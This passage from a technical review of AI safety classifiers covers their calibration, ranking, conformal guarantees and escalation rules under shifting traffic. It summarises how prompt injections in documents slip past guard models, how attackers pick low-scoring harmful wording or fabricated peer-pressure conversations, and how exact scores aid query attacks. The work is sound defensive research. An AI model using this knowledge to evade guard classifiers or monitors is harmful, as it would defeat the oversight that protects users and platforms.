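The attack-only figure can mislead too. Every attack has a correct label of 1, so the attack-only ECE is 1 minus the average score of the attacks. The classifier that always outputs 0.20, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated overall but has an attack-only ECE of 0.80. When attacks are rare and hard to recognise, a calibrated classifier should give them low scores. The attack-only ECE of 0.907 therefore shows that the attacks received low scores, but not that those scores were wrong as probabilities.

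The low scores also caused limited harm in this case. With its threshold at 0.004, the detector still caught 78% of the attacks, but it flagged 14.5% of benign documents instead of the intended 1%.

### Lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

An operator can correct a misplaced threshold by moving it, but this doesn't help if the classifier no longer tends to score attacks higher than benign inputs. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on hijacks, which is worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of benign documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99.3% of hijacks, and the two Prompt-Guard models missed 96% and 100%. These miss rates are higher than those in the table because the frozen thresholds flagged more than 1% of benign documents (39.7% for ProtectAI-v2).

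The ranking is lost partly because the detectors respond to harmful wording rather than to the presence of an instruction in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside documents. Both Prompt-Guard models scored them below 0.05 either way. Since all three detectors give these instructions low scores inside documents, disagreement among the detectors gives little warning of such injections.

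The prompted judge had a different problem, a threshold set too high for this traffic. It flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, a tenth of the intended rate, and missed 80.5% of hijacks, even though its AUROC on them was 0.909. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which may be too optimistic. Lowering the threshold would catch more hijacks, but AUROC doesn't show how many it would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. The larger Prompt-Guard model had a similar AUROC of 0.894 on harmful text, yet it still missed 68.3% of those attacks after its threshold was reset to flag 1% of benign documents.

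Some of the injections that the classifiers missed did work. Biswas ran the document injections against two chat models with no other defence, and 41% to 43% of them worked. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard model, missed injections worked about as often as caught ones, so a low score did not mean that an injection would fail.

### Does ranking survive better than calibration?

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested ranking and calibration on unfamiliar data for a different event, whether a guard's verdict is correct. The method is meant for companies that can't read their users' messages and so can't check the verdicts themselves. A second model takes the message and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. Faulkner and colleagues trained this model on 12 public datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating the process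 until every dataset had been the test set.

They tried five such models with each of three guards. The average ECE ranged from 20.6% to 35.4%, so none of the models was well calibrated on new data. AUROC ranged from 0.554, barely better than guessing, to 0.781. A fine-tuned Phi-4 model was the best at ranking for all three guards, with AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.781.

Ranking by these scores could still help an operator decide which verdicts to accept. With the best model for each guard, the operator could keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of verdicts at an error rate of 15%, compared with 31% to 42% for the guards overall. But Faulkner and colleagues set the cut-offs using the test labels, which an operator with new traffic doesn't have. Their abstention results also pool all 13 datasets, so some of the gain may come from recognising hard datasets instead of individual mistakes.

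The study gives more support for using such scores to rank messages than for using them as probabilities. It doesn't report the same measures on familiar data, so we can't tell whether ranking or calibration deteriorated more. Biswas's results also include cases where ranking collapsed. Lek and colleagues provide better evidence that a classifier can rank well even when it is poorly calibrated. They found that Qwen3Guard ranked messages well despite its high ECE.

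Research on other kinds of classifiers gives little reason to expect an easy fix. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Snoek and colleagues as evidence that many measures of uncertainty become less reliable when the data shifts. In its own experiments, which include a cancer detector applied to images from a different hospital, classifiers that were supposed to abstain when unsure made wrong predictions with high confidence as the shift grew. On familiar images, deep ensembles improved both calibration and the choice of which cases to accept.

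*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested these repairs on satellite images obscured by clouds. Fitting a temperature on clear images left one model's ECE essentially unchanged, moving it from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped but remained badly calibrated. A third method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Temperature scaling can't adjust for clouds that were absent from its calibration data, and a temperature fitted on last year's messages probably can't adjust a guard's confidence for new kinds of messages either. However, a small sample of new labels may be enough to recalibrate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites work in which 50 labelled examples from the new data recovered most of the lost calibration.

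### Reweighting conformal sets

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to restore the conformal guarantee when the inputs change. It gives more influence to calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. The weight of a message x is:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 80% of the calibration messages are in English and 20% in Polish, while the new traffic has the opposite mix. Each English message gets a weight of 0.25 and each Polish one a weight of 4. The method then picks the cut-off so that the messages below it account for 90% of the total weight, rather than 90% of the number of messages. That total includes the new message's weight. The weighting restores coverage if the weights are accurate and P(y | x) has not changed.

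Operators have to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained a model to distinguish old messages from new ones using a safety classifier's internal activations, and converted the model's odds into weights. This failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with a few hundred messages the model could separate old from new perfectly. It gave every calibration message very low odds of being new, so all of them received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the cut-off was almost the same as with no weights.

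Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights largely solved this problem in one test, where the new traffic was jailbreaks from public collections. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many attacks an operator would catch. Leong didn't measure how often the sets were correct only because they contained both labels. The calibration messages were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the class also changed completely, and weighting benign messages can't in general show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

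Other studies are more encouraging about the method. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also estimates weights from representations of prompts, but regularises the weights. It reports better coverage than the standard method when the subject of exam questions changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that new traffic is an unknown mixture of familiar groups, and uses a second classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to. Its proof requires this classifier to meet a strict form of calibration, so the operator must first solve another calibration problem.

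### Updating conformal sets as labels arrive

Online conformal methods adjust the cut-off as labels arrive, without modelling the shift. They make the sets larger after mistakes and smaller after successes. The best-known version, adaptive conformal inference by Gibbs and Candès, needs the correct label after every prediction, but a moderation system usually gets a label only when it escalates a message.

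Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, designed a method for this situation. It escalates each message with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise returns a set of labels. When a label arrives, it calculates how each candidate cut-off would have performed on that message and weights the result by 1/ε, because the message represents about 1/ε similar ones. It then more often chooses cut-offs that have performed well.

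For T messages and M candidate cut-offs, with ε = T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least:

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

The operator chooses β. With a million messages and 32 cut-offs, the method would escalate about 10,000 messages and guarantee coverage within 4.7 percentage points of β. With 6,404 messages, the size of one of the paper's tests, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 25 points.

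In that test, Skalse and colleagues used a small classifier that assigned prompts to 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. They trained it on ordinary prompts and tested it on prompts rewritten to disguise harmful requests. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on the rewritten ones. With 64 cut-offs and β at 0.75, the method produced sets of about three labels, which included the correct label for 72.1% of the rewritten prompts. Adaptive conformal inference achieved similar coverage with smaller sets, but it used the correct label for every prompt, while the new method used about 5% of them.

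Random escalation can find confident mistakes that escalating only uncertain messages would miss, but it finds few of them when harm is rare. In the million-message service, 10,000 random escalations would include about one of the 100 harmful messages each day. The guarantee also applies to coverage of all messages together, not to coverage of harmful messages, and it assumes that the messages don't depend on the system's earlier decisions.

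### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A conformal method can also test whether old calibration data still describe current attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* groups jailbreak prompts by source, meaning an attack method applied to a particular chat model. For each known source k, it measures how far a new prompt's activations are from that source and computes a p-value:

p_k = (1 + calibration prompts at least as far from source k) / (1 + all calibration prompts from source k)

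A small p_k is evidence that the prompt didn't come from source k. One prompt is weak evidence, so the test averages −ln p_k over the last ten prompts. If they come from source k, the average should be about 1. The test then takes the lowest average across all known sources and raises an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. It uses the lowest because every prompt is far from most sources. An alarm means that the recent prompts fit even the best-matching known source poorly.

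This test detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen source, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. New attacks that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. In a replay of recorded attacks, Prompt Guard 2 alone intercepted 30.4% of successful jailbreaks. Escalating every prompt after an alarm raised that share to 37.4% or 40.0%, assuming escalation always prevents the harmful reply.

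However, the streams contained only attack prompts. In the million-message service, an operator would first have to find the 100 harmful messages, and the classifier used to find them may miss the new attacks.

Monitoring all traffic avoids that step but gives a weaker signal. Leong compared the distribution of the latest 100 scores with a reference sample. In a simulation, this reliably detected a change only once at least 20% of messages were of the new kind. Another test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change when 4% of messages were of the new kind, after about 930 messages. Neither would detect harmful messages rising from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic. Varied benign traffic also raised the first test's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

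### When the meaning of harm changes

Suppose the operator bans all discussion of how past security breaches worked. The Equifax question now violates the policy, so its unchanged score of 0.97 is now appropriate. Requests for the history of a breach may still score 0.03, and those verdicts are now wrong. The margins, conformal sets and disagreement among classifiers stay the same, because neither the messages nor the classifiers have changed.

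*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares this kind of shift with a changed base rate, using requests to a virtual assistant. Its system accepts a prediction only when the estimated accuracy of accepted predictions is high enough. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the actual accuracy of accepted predictions fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new rates restored it to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

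When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, reweighting had no effect, since P_new(x) / P_old(x) is 1 for every request. After a shift of 5%, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests accepted. After a shift of 10%, the recalibrated system accepted nothing. Monitoring detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

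An operator who changes a policy at least knows when the definition of harm changed. If the traffic has stayed the same, the operator only needs to relabel old calibration messages under the new policy to recalibrate the scores and conformal cut-offs. But if the classifier now ranks banned messages below permitted ones, it needs new instructions or retraining.

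## How each measure behaves when an attacker chooses the input

An attacker looks for harmful messages that score below the threshold. Ordinary changes in traffic also bring new messages, but nobody has chosen them for their scores.

### Why a low score stops meaning a low risk

The argument against trusting calibrated scores under attack has four steps:

1. A calibrated score matches the frequency of harm in one particular population of messages.
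2. Some harmful messages in that population get low scores. Calibration itself implies this, because if 100,000 messages score 0.001, about 100 of them are harmful.
3. Attackers want the system to allow their messages, so they send low-scoring harmful messages far more often than other users do.
4. These attacks raise the harmful share at low scores, while the scores stay the same.

Suppose attackers add 1,000 such messages to the 100,000. Now 1,100 of 101,000 messages are harmful, so the true rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. For N messages with a calibrated score s and A added attacks:

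true rate = (sN + A) / (N + A)

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) illustrates the first step with a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on one group of inputs and miscalibrated on another. The paper uses selection to improve calibration, and here keeping only the first group removes the calibration error. An attacker can instead choose inputs from the second group.

The third step is the least certain, because attackers may not find many low-scoring messages. If they add only 10, the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11% and the score remains nearly accurate, although all 10 attacks get through.

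The shift that corrects for a changed base rate doesn't help here, because it assumes that harmful messages keep their usual spread of scores, and attackers change that spread. Suppose 97 of 100 messages that scored 0.97 were harmful, and the senders of 60 of the harmful ones switch to wording that scores 0.001. Of the 40 messages still scoring 0.97, 37 are harmful, or 92.5%. The high score now overstates the risk and the low score understates it, so no single shift can correct both.

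In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found that attacks can significantly harm calibration. They derived limits on how bad the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE) can become when an attacker may change each input only slightly. But a classifier with a low worst-case ECE could still miss many attacks, as one with a low ordinary ECE can.

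### Does frequent recalibration solve this?

The operator can label recent messages and recalibrate every day. If they label 1,000 random messages from those that score 0.001, about 11 will be harmful instead of the expected 1, which is enough to show that the calibration is off. They can then replace 0.001 with 0.011.

The new score is accurate, but it is the same for the 1,100 harmful messages and the 99,900 benign ones. Blocking them all would cause 99,900 false alarms, and allowing them all would let every attack through. From recalibration, the operator can learn that attacks are getting through, but not which messages they are.

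The labels may also be missing, because messages that score 0.001 are the least likely to be escalated and labelled. Random checks, as in the online method of Skalse and colleagues, avoid this gap. Skalse and colleagues also prove that no cleverer way of choosing which messages to label can improve on a fixed random rate in the worst case. But their guarantee covers only attackers who don't react to what the system does. Real attackers can react, because they see which of their messages the system blocks, and Skalse and colleagues leave this case to future work.

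Labels also arrive late. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study how online conformal methods can cope with this, without making assumptions about how the data arise. If the system can wait for every label, its average error over T messages differs from the target by at most:

B / (ηT) + (d + 1) / T

Here B is the largest possible misfit score, η is the size of each adjustment to the cut-off and d is the longest delay, in messages. With a million messages and a delay of up to 10,000, the second term is 1 percentage point.

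Review teams can follow only a limited number of pending cases. Wang and Simeone's method picks cases at random and gives extra weight to the labels that arrive to make up for the missing ones. If the team can follow K cases at a time, the error gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)). Ignoring constant factors, this is 10% for one case and about 2% for five in the same example. A small capacity, on the order of ln(T/d), is enough to match the rate for a team that can follow every case.

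This is a strong result about a long-run average, but an attacker may need only a short period of success. Attacks can get through until their labels arrive, and the method can still meet its target by being more cautious afterwards. The average also includes benign messages, so when harmful messages are rare, missing all of them would barely change it.

### When a margin becomes a distance

A large margin protects against small changes to the input only if the classifier can't react too strongly to them. The Lipschitz constant L measures this reaction. It is the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input. For a classifier with a single logit z and a threshold of 0.5, no change smaller than this distance can flip the decision:

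certified distance = |z| / L

The Equifax question's logit of 3.5 gives a certified distance of 3.5 if L is 1, but only 0.0035 if L is 1,000. Doubling all the logits also doubles L, so the certified distance doesn't depend on the logits' arbitrary scale, as the raw margin does. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and stress that a large margin is not evidence of robustness without one.

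Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers is an easy way to get an upper limit on L, but the limit is usually too high to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, and train them to produce large margins. Hinge loss is a common choice for this training, but it can discard the information needed for calibrated probabilities. A modified form of logistic loss is an alternative.

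These methods don't yet work well for language models. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) has certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A linear probe has a known constant, ‖w‖, but this certifies a distance in activation space, while an attacker changes the text.

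For text, *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius as a number of tokens. If the radius is 2, replacing up to two tokens cannot change the verdict. Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates without a Lipschitz constant. It makes many copies of a message, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's outputs.

Suppose this average is p for a harmful message, and an attacker then replaces d of its tokens. In a share β^d of the copies, all the replaced tokens are hidden, so these copies look just like copies of the original message. In the worst case, the detector outputs 0 for all the other copies. The new average is therefore at least:

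p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1, even a p of 1 guarantees an average of only 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two, so a certificate is possible only if the threshold is very low.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a million random copies of a message for each certificate. They set the threshold at 0.000046, so the message would be flagged if the detector flagged 46 of the copies. On 50 harmful requests, masking gave four prompted detectors average certified radii of 1.0 to 2.0 tokens. In a smaller test, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using benign prompts, but they give no independent estimate of its false-positive rate. A detector that already rates the Equifax question as suspicious would almost certainly flag it at this threshold.

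The radii are short partly because a short request can lose its harmful meaning after a few changes. Chen and colleagues estimate that removing about three key tokens is typically enough, so no detector should keep flagging such a request through many arbitrary replacements. The larger problem is that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a 79% probability of being unsafe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 10%. The two sentences have no words in common, so a certificate for two replaced tokens would not cover this change.

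Pinneri and Louizos also report that, for ShieldGemma models, paraphrasing changed the verdict on 50% of ambiguous replies before temperature scaling and 3% after. Temperature scaling does not change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the improvement must come from a change in which replies count as ambiguous.

### Conformal sets under attack

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that adversarial inputs break exchangeability, which invalidates the conformal guarantee. Robust conformal methods restore the guarantee if the attacker starts from a message exchangeable with the calibration data and changes it by no more than a fixed amount.

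Robust conformal methods maintain coverage under attack by including a label whenever the original message's set might have contained it. For example, the weaker classifier from the conformal section includes "harmful" for scores of at least 0.4 and "safe" for scores up to 0.6. If an attacker can move a score by at most 0.2, the robust version includes "harmful" for scores of at least 0.2 and "safe" for scores up to 0.8. Whenever the original message's set contained the correct label, the changed message's set does too, so coverage stays at 90% or higher.

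The downside is that every score from 0.2 to 0.8 now gets both labels. If an attacker can move scores by 0.4, the cut-offs reach 0 and 1, and every message gets both labels. The guarantee then holds only because the system escalates everything. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) describes large sets as a drawback of an earlier robust method based on randomized smoothing.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a method that needs only one random copy of each message. Its guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over the random noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break the coverage.

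*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead calibrates on inputs that have already been attacked. In the experiments, stronger attacks during calibration changed coverage in a predictable direction. A suitable strength kept coverage near the target for a range of later attacks, but the operator still has to guess that range.

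For safety classifiers, these limits on the attacker are hard to justify. The methods need a provable bound on how far the score can move. For text, such bounds cover only a few tokens. The methods also assume that the attacker starts from a message like those in the calibration data, but an attacker can write a completely new one.

### Conformal prediction under social pressure

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) shows how a conformal guarantee can fail when an attacker controls only part of what a model reads. Hu and Su asked four open models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone, and they used these answers to set the conformal cut-off for 90% coverage. They then repeated the questions with a fabricated conversation in which six other participants all gave the same wrong answer.

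Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, but rose to between 93% and 95% when the participants disagreed or were all correct. Models that were equally confident when answering alone reacted differently to pressure. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 0.75 for Qwen-7B but only 0.15 for Gemma-9B.

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and tested a simple escalation rule on the result. The system acts if the conformal set contains one answer and escalates to a human otherwise. Each test typically had about 64 cases where pressure changed the top answer from correct to wrong. In 12.1% of these cases, or only about 8 questions, the set contained only a wrong answer, so the system acted on it without escalating. The rate was 71.4% for a single larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, although it was the most confident of the models before the pressure.

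More cautious sets reduced these errors, mostly by escalating almost everything:

| Method | Average set size under pressure (of 4) | Share of questions the system acts on | Single wrong answer, among flipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90% coverage | 2.4 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Standard, 95% coverage | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Recalibrated on answers under pressure | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 4.0 | 4.5% without pressure | 0% |

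Without pressure, the standard method acted on 44.6% of questions. Adaptive prediction sets add answers, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. That level was 0.9997 here, so the sets nearly always contained all four answers.

Reweighting the calibration data didn't help because the questions were the same, so every weight was 1. An operator could treat the conversation as part of the input, but the attacker can change the conversation at any time, so there is no stable distribution from which to compute weights.

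The study includes no safety classifiers, so its percentages don't apply to them. A guard fine-tuned to label text may resist social pressure better or worse than a general model. But guards and prompted judges also read conversations and documents that attackers can write, and calibration on ordinary text doesn't show how attacks will change their scores. Moderation is harder in one respect, because the attacker can change the whole message, while Hu and Su's attacker can't change the question.

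### One attack against several classifiers

Using several classifiers makes an attack harder only if one often catches messages that another misses. Suppose each classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, and an attacker's attempts are independent. Getting past one classifier then takes an average of 10 attempts. Getting past two takes 100 if the classifiers' errors are independent, but only about 18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Getting past three takes 1,000 if their errors are independent, and an operator may notice an account with hundreds of flagged messages.

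Once a message gets past every filter, disagreement gives no warning, because all the verdicts are "safe".

Averaging scores doesn't help either if the attack moves them all in the same direction. Hu and Su looked at questions where the four models' averaged scores were uncertain but the conformal set built from them normally still contained the correct answer. Pressure cut coverage of these questions from 87% to 47%. When each model was assessed alone on its own equivalent questions, three of the four kept coverage between 69% and 76%. All four models had read the same fabricated conversation, so their errors did not cancel out.

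### Should users see the scores?

Exact scores can help an attacker because they show whether a change to a message brought it closer to the threshold, even if the system still blocks it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks using scores typically succeed more often, and with fewer attempts, than attacks using only the decision.

Hiding the scores doesn't remove the threat, because some attacks need only the predicted label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes distorting the scores without changing that label, and acknowledges that this doesn't stop such attacks. Distortion can also make the scores less useful to honest customers who set their own thresholds, though *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) reports a way of altering scores that both hinders attackers and improves calibration.

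Hu and Su measured how much scores help an attacker choose targets. Their attackers didn't know the correct answers and applied pressure to only 10% of the questions:

| How the attacker chose the questions | Fall in coverage on those questions (points) |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 |
| Largest conformal sets, without seeing scores | 37.9 |
| Lowest confidence of a separate model | 36.4 |
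| At random | 14.3 |

Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86% in the first case, so an operator monitoring the average could easily have missed the attack. Hiding the scores would have made little difference here, because a separate model was nearly as good at finding vulnerable questions. But this experiment was about choosing which questions to attack, and scores may matter more to an attacker searching for wording that gets through.

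It therefore makes sense for the operator of a hosted classifier to keep exact scores private and show users only the decision. Hiding the scores gives little protection if the classifier's weights are public, as they are for Llama Guard and many other guard models, because an attacker can compute the scores without contacting the service.

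## Deriving escalation rules from costs and review capacity

Once a message has a score, the operator has to allow it, block it or escalate it. If the score is a calibrated probability, the operator can work out the best choice from the score and the costs of missing a harmful message, blocking a harmless one and reviewing a message.

### The three-action rule

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

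- allow: 100p
- block: 5(1 − p)
- escalate: 1

Escalating is cheaper than allowing if 100p > 1, which means p is above 0.01. It is cheaper than blocking if 5(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below 0.80. The operator should therefore allow messages below 0.01, block those above 0.80 and escalate the rest. For a miss cost M, a false-alarm cost F and a review cost R, the rule is to escalate when:

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

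Without reviewers, the best cut-off is where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. Setting 100p equal to 5(1 − p) gives p = 5/105, or about 0.048. A review saves the most at this point, where either choice has an expected cost of about 4.76. If a review cost more than that, no message would be worth escalating.

In the million-message service, 90 of the 1,090 messages flagged each day are harmful. Allowing all the flagged messages would cost 9,000, blocking them all 5,000 and reviewing them all 1,090. The Equifax question has a score of 0.97, and an operator who reads that as a probability would block it, expecting a cost of 0.15. If the operator knew that only 8% of flags are correct, they would send the question to a reviewer, who would clear it.

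### Why the band should not be centred on 0.5

The rule goes back to Chow, who studied classifiers with a "reject option" in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes with equal error costs. If either error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the classifier should decline to decide when p is between c and 1 − c. This band is centred on 0.5 only because the two errors cost the same.

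Suppose the operator with costs of 100, 5 and 1 escalates messages between 0.3 and 0.7, allows those below and blocks those above. A message at 0.2 gets through at an expected cost of 20, although blocking it would cost 4 and reviewing it 1. A band centred on 0.5 that started at 0.01 would have to end at 0.99, so reviewers would also see messages between 0.80 and 0.99, which are cheaper to block. Reviewing those messages wastes less than 1 per message, whereas allowing a message just below 0.3 wastes about 29. The same asymmetry explains why Yadav found that escalating comments with recalibrated scores near 0.5 was worse than choosing comments at random.

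Overconfidence pushes scores out of the escalation band, so fewer messages reach a reviewer. Suppose a guard's logits are 2.5 times too large, and the operator escalates raw scores between 0.01 and 0.80. The true probabilities of the escalated messages run only from 0.14 to 0.64. The system allows every message with a true probability below 0.14, including some with an expected cost of more than 13. The reasoning guard that gave 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1 would send almost nothing to a reviewer. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are substantially wrong.

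Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured this effect in classifiers that predict the days when a river is too warm for salmon. They used similar costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. Escalating by the classifier's own confidence cost 0.416 per day with a reasonably calibrated classifier. With a deliberately overconfident one, it cost 1.478 per day, more than reviewing every day would have cost.

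They also trained a second model to estimate how likely the classifier was to be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but using it cost more, at 0.567 per day. One likely reason is that the cut-off for a "safe" verdict is an error probability of 0.01, and the second model had only 1,195 training examples from which to learn such small probabilities. Safety classifiers have the same problem. If 10 of 1,000 labelled messages with similar scores are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the operator can't tell whether it is above or below the cut-off.

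### Rules that need only a ranking

Operators who can't quantify the harm of a miss, or who don't trust their scores as probabilities, can instead send the highest-scoring k per cent of messages to review, fill a queue of fixed length, or set a threshold that flags a chosen share of benign messages. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the share of escalated cases when the bottleneck is reviewers' speed rather than the cost of each review.

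Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these approaches are closely related. They compare three goals: minimising total cost when each escalation has a fixed cost, deciding as many cases as possible within an error limit, and making as few errors as possible while deciding a fixed share of cases. The last two are forms of selective classification. For all three, the best strategy is to rank cases by the expected cost of deciding them automatically and escalate those above a cut-off. Only the cut-off differs, so any score that ranks cases in the right order will work once its cut-off is set. Learn Then Test is one way to find the cut-off for an error limit.

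However, the right order for review can differ from the order of harm scores. With costs of 100 and 5, the expected cost of an automatic decision is the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p), which rises to 4.76 at p = 0.048 and then falls. A message at 0.02 has an expected cost of 2 and one at 0.70 has 1.5, so the message at 0.02 should go to review first. An operator who knows only that the second message has a larger margin can't work this out. If the system allows every message that nobody reviews, the expected cost is 100p, so sending the highest scores first is correct and margins are as good as probabilities for filling the queue.

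A ranking still doesn't show whether the queue is long enough. Suppose reviewers in the million-message service already check all 1,090 flags, and the next 1,000 messages in the ranking contain 5 of the 10 harmful ones that the filter misses. Reviewing them would cost 1,000 and prevent 500 in harm, so the queue should not be extended. If harm becomes ten times as common, the next 1,000 messages contain about 50 harmful ones, and reviewing them prevents 5,000 in harm for the same cost. The order of the messages and the AUROC are the same in both cases, and only the probabilities differ.

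Holding the false-positive rate constant has the same limitation. A rate of 0.1% gives reviewers about 1,000 benign messages a day whatever the base rate is, which makes staffing predictable. But the operator can't tell from that rate whether a longer queue would be worth the added cost.

### When reviewers run out of time

Human review can cover only a tiny share of a large platform's content. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

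When reviewers can't handle every message between 0.01 and 0.80, each review uses time that another message could have had. The operator can account for this by raising the price of a review until the queue is short enough:

| Effective price of a review | Escalate from | Escalate up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The band shrinks towards 0.048, where a review saves the most, not towards 0.5. Yu and colleagues prove that, with capacity for k reviews, it is best to review the k cases with the largest expected savings, provided each review saves something.

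Lykouris and Weng argue that the expected loss required to escalate a post should rise with the length of the review queue. Moderation systems typically use two fixed thresholds, which send too many posts to review at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng's rule escalates a post only if the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier exceeds an estimate of the delay that escalating it would cause, which grows with the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule worked substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

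When messages differ in severity, the order of review should depend on the cost of errors and the time each review takes, as well as the probability of harm. Suppose missing a certain kind of threat costs 1,000, missing a mild insult costs 10, and a false alarm costs 5 for either. Allowing a message with a 0.004 probability of being the threat has an expected cost of 4, and allowing one with a 0.30 probability of being the insult has an expected cost of 3. Both are lower than the expected cost of blocking. Reviewers should see the possible threat first, although it is much less likely to be real. But if it takes ten times as long to review, they prevent more expected harm per hour by starting with the possible insult.

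*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two review queues on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The first queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The second also considered how serious each error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it. With time to review 20% of the answers, both queues selected about 40% of the wrong ones for review, but the second left 71.6% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for the first.

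The second queue did worse when the researchers weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, because serious errors tended to be harder to correct. In moderation, a reviewer can usually just block a harmful message, so ease of correction matters less than severity and review time.

### Conformal sets and disagreement as triggers

An operator can also escalate every message whose conformal set contains both labels. This rule assumes that new messages are exchangeable with the calibration data, but it doesn't require calibrated scores or costs. In the basic version, these are the messages that score between 1 − q and q. That band is centred on 0.5, so it has the fault described above whenever misses and false alarms have different costs.

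Calibrating each class separately removes the symmetry. The operator could then reproduce the band from 0.01 to 0.80 by allowing the right share of harmful messages to score below 0.01 and the right share of benign ones to score above 0.80. But finding those shares requires the costs and probabilities that the conformal method was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also doesn't limit the queue's length, since with a weak classifier almost every message can receive both labels.

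Escalating disagreements assumes that the classifiers make different mistakes and that their scores or votes are comparable. Even then, disagreement isn't always worth a review. Recall the three filters with independent errors, which each catch 90% of harm and flag 0.1% of benign messages. Their disagreements break down as follows:

| Filters that flag the message | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful | Cheapest action |
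|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7 | 2,994 | 0.09% | allow |
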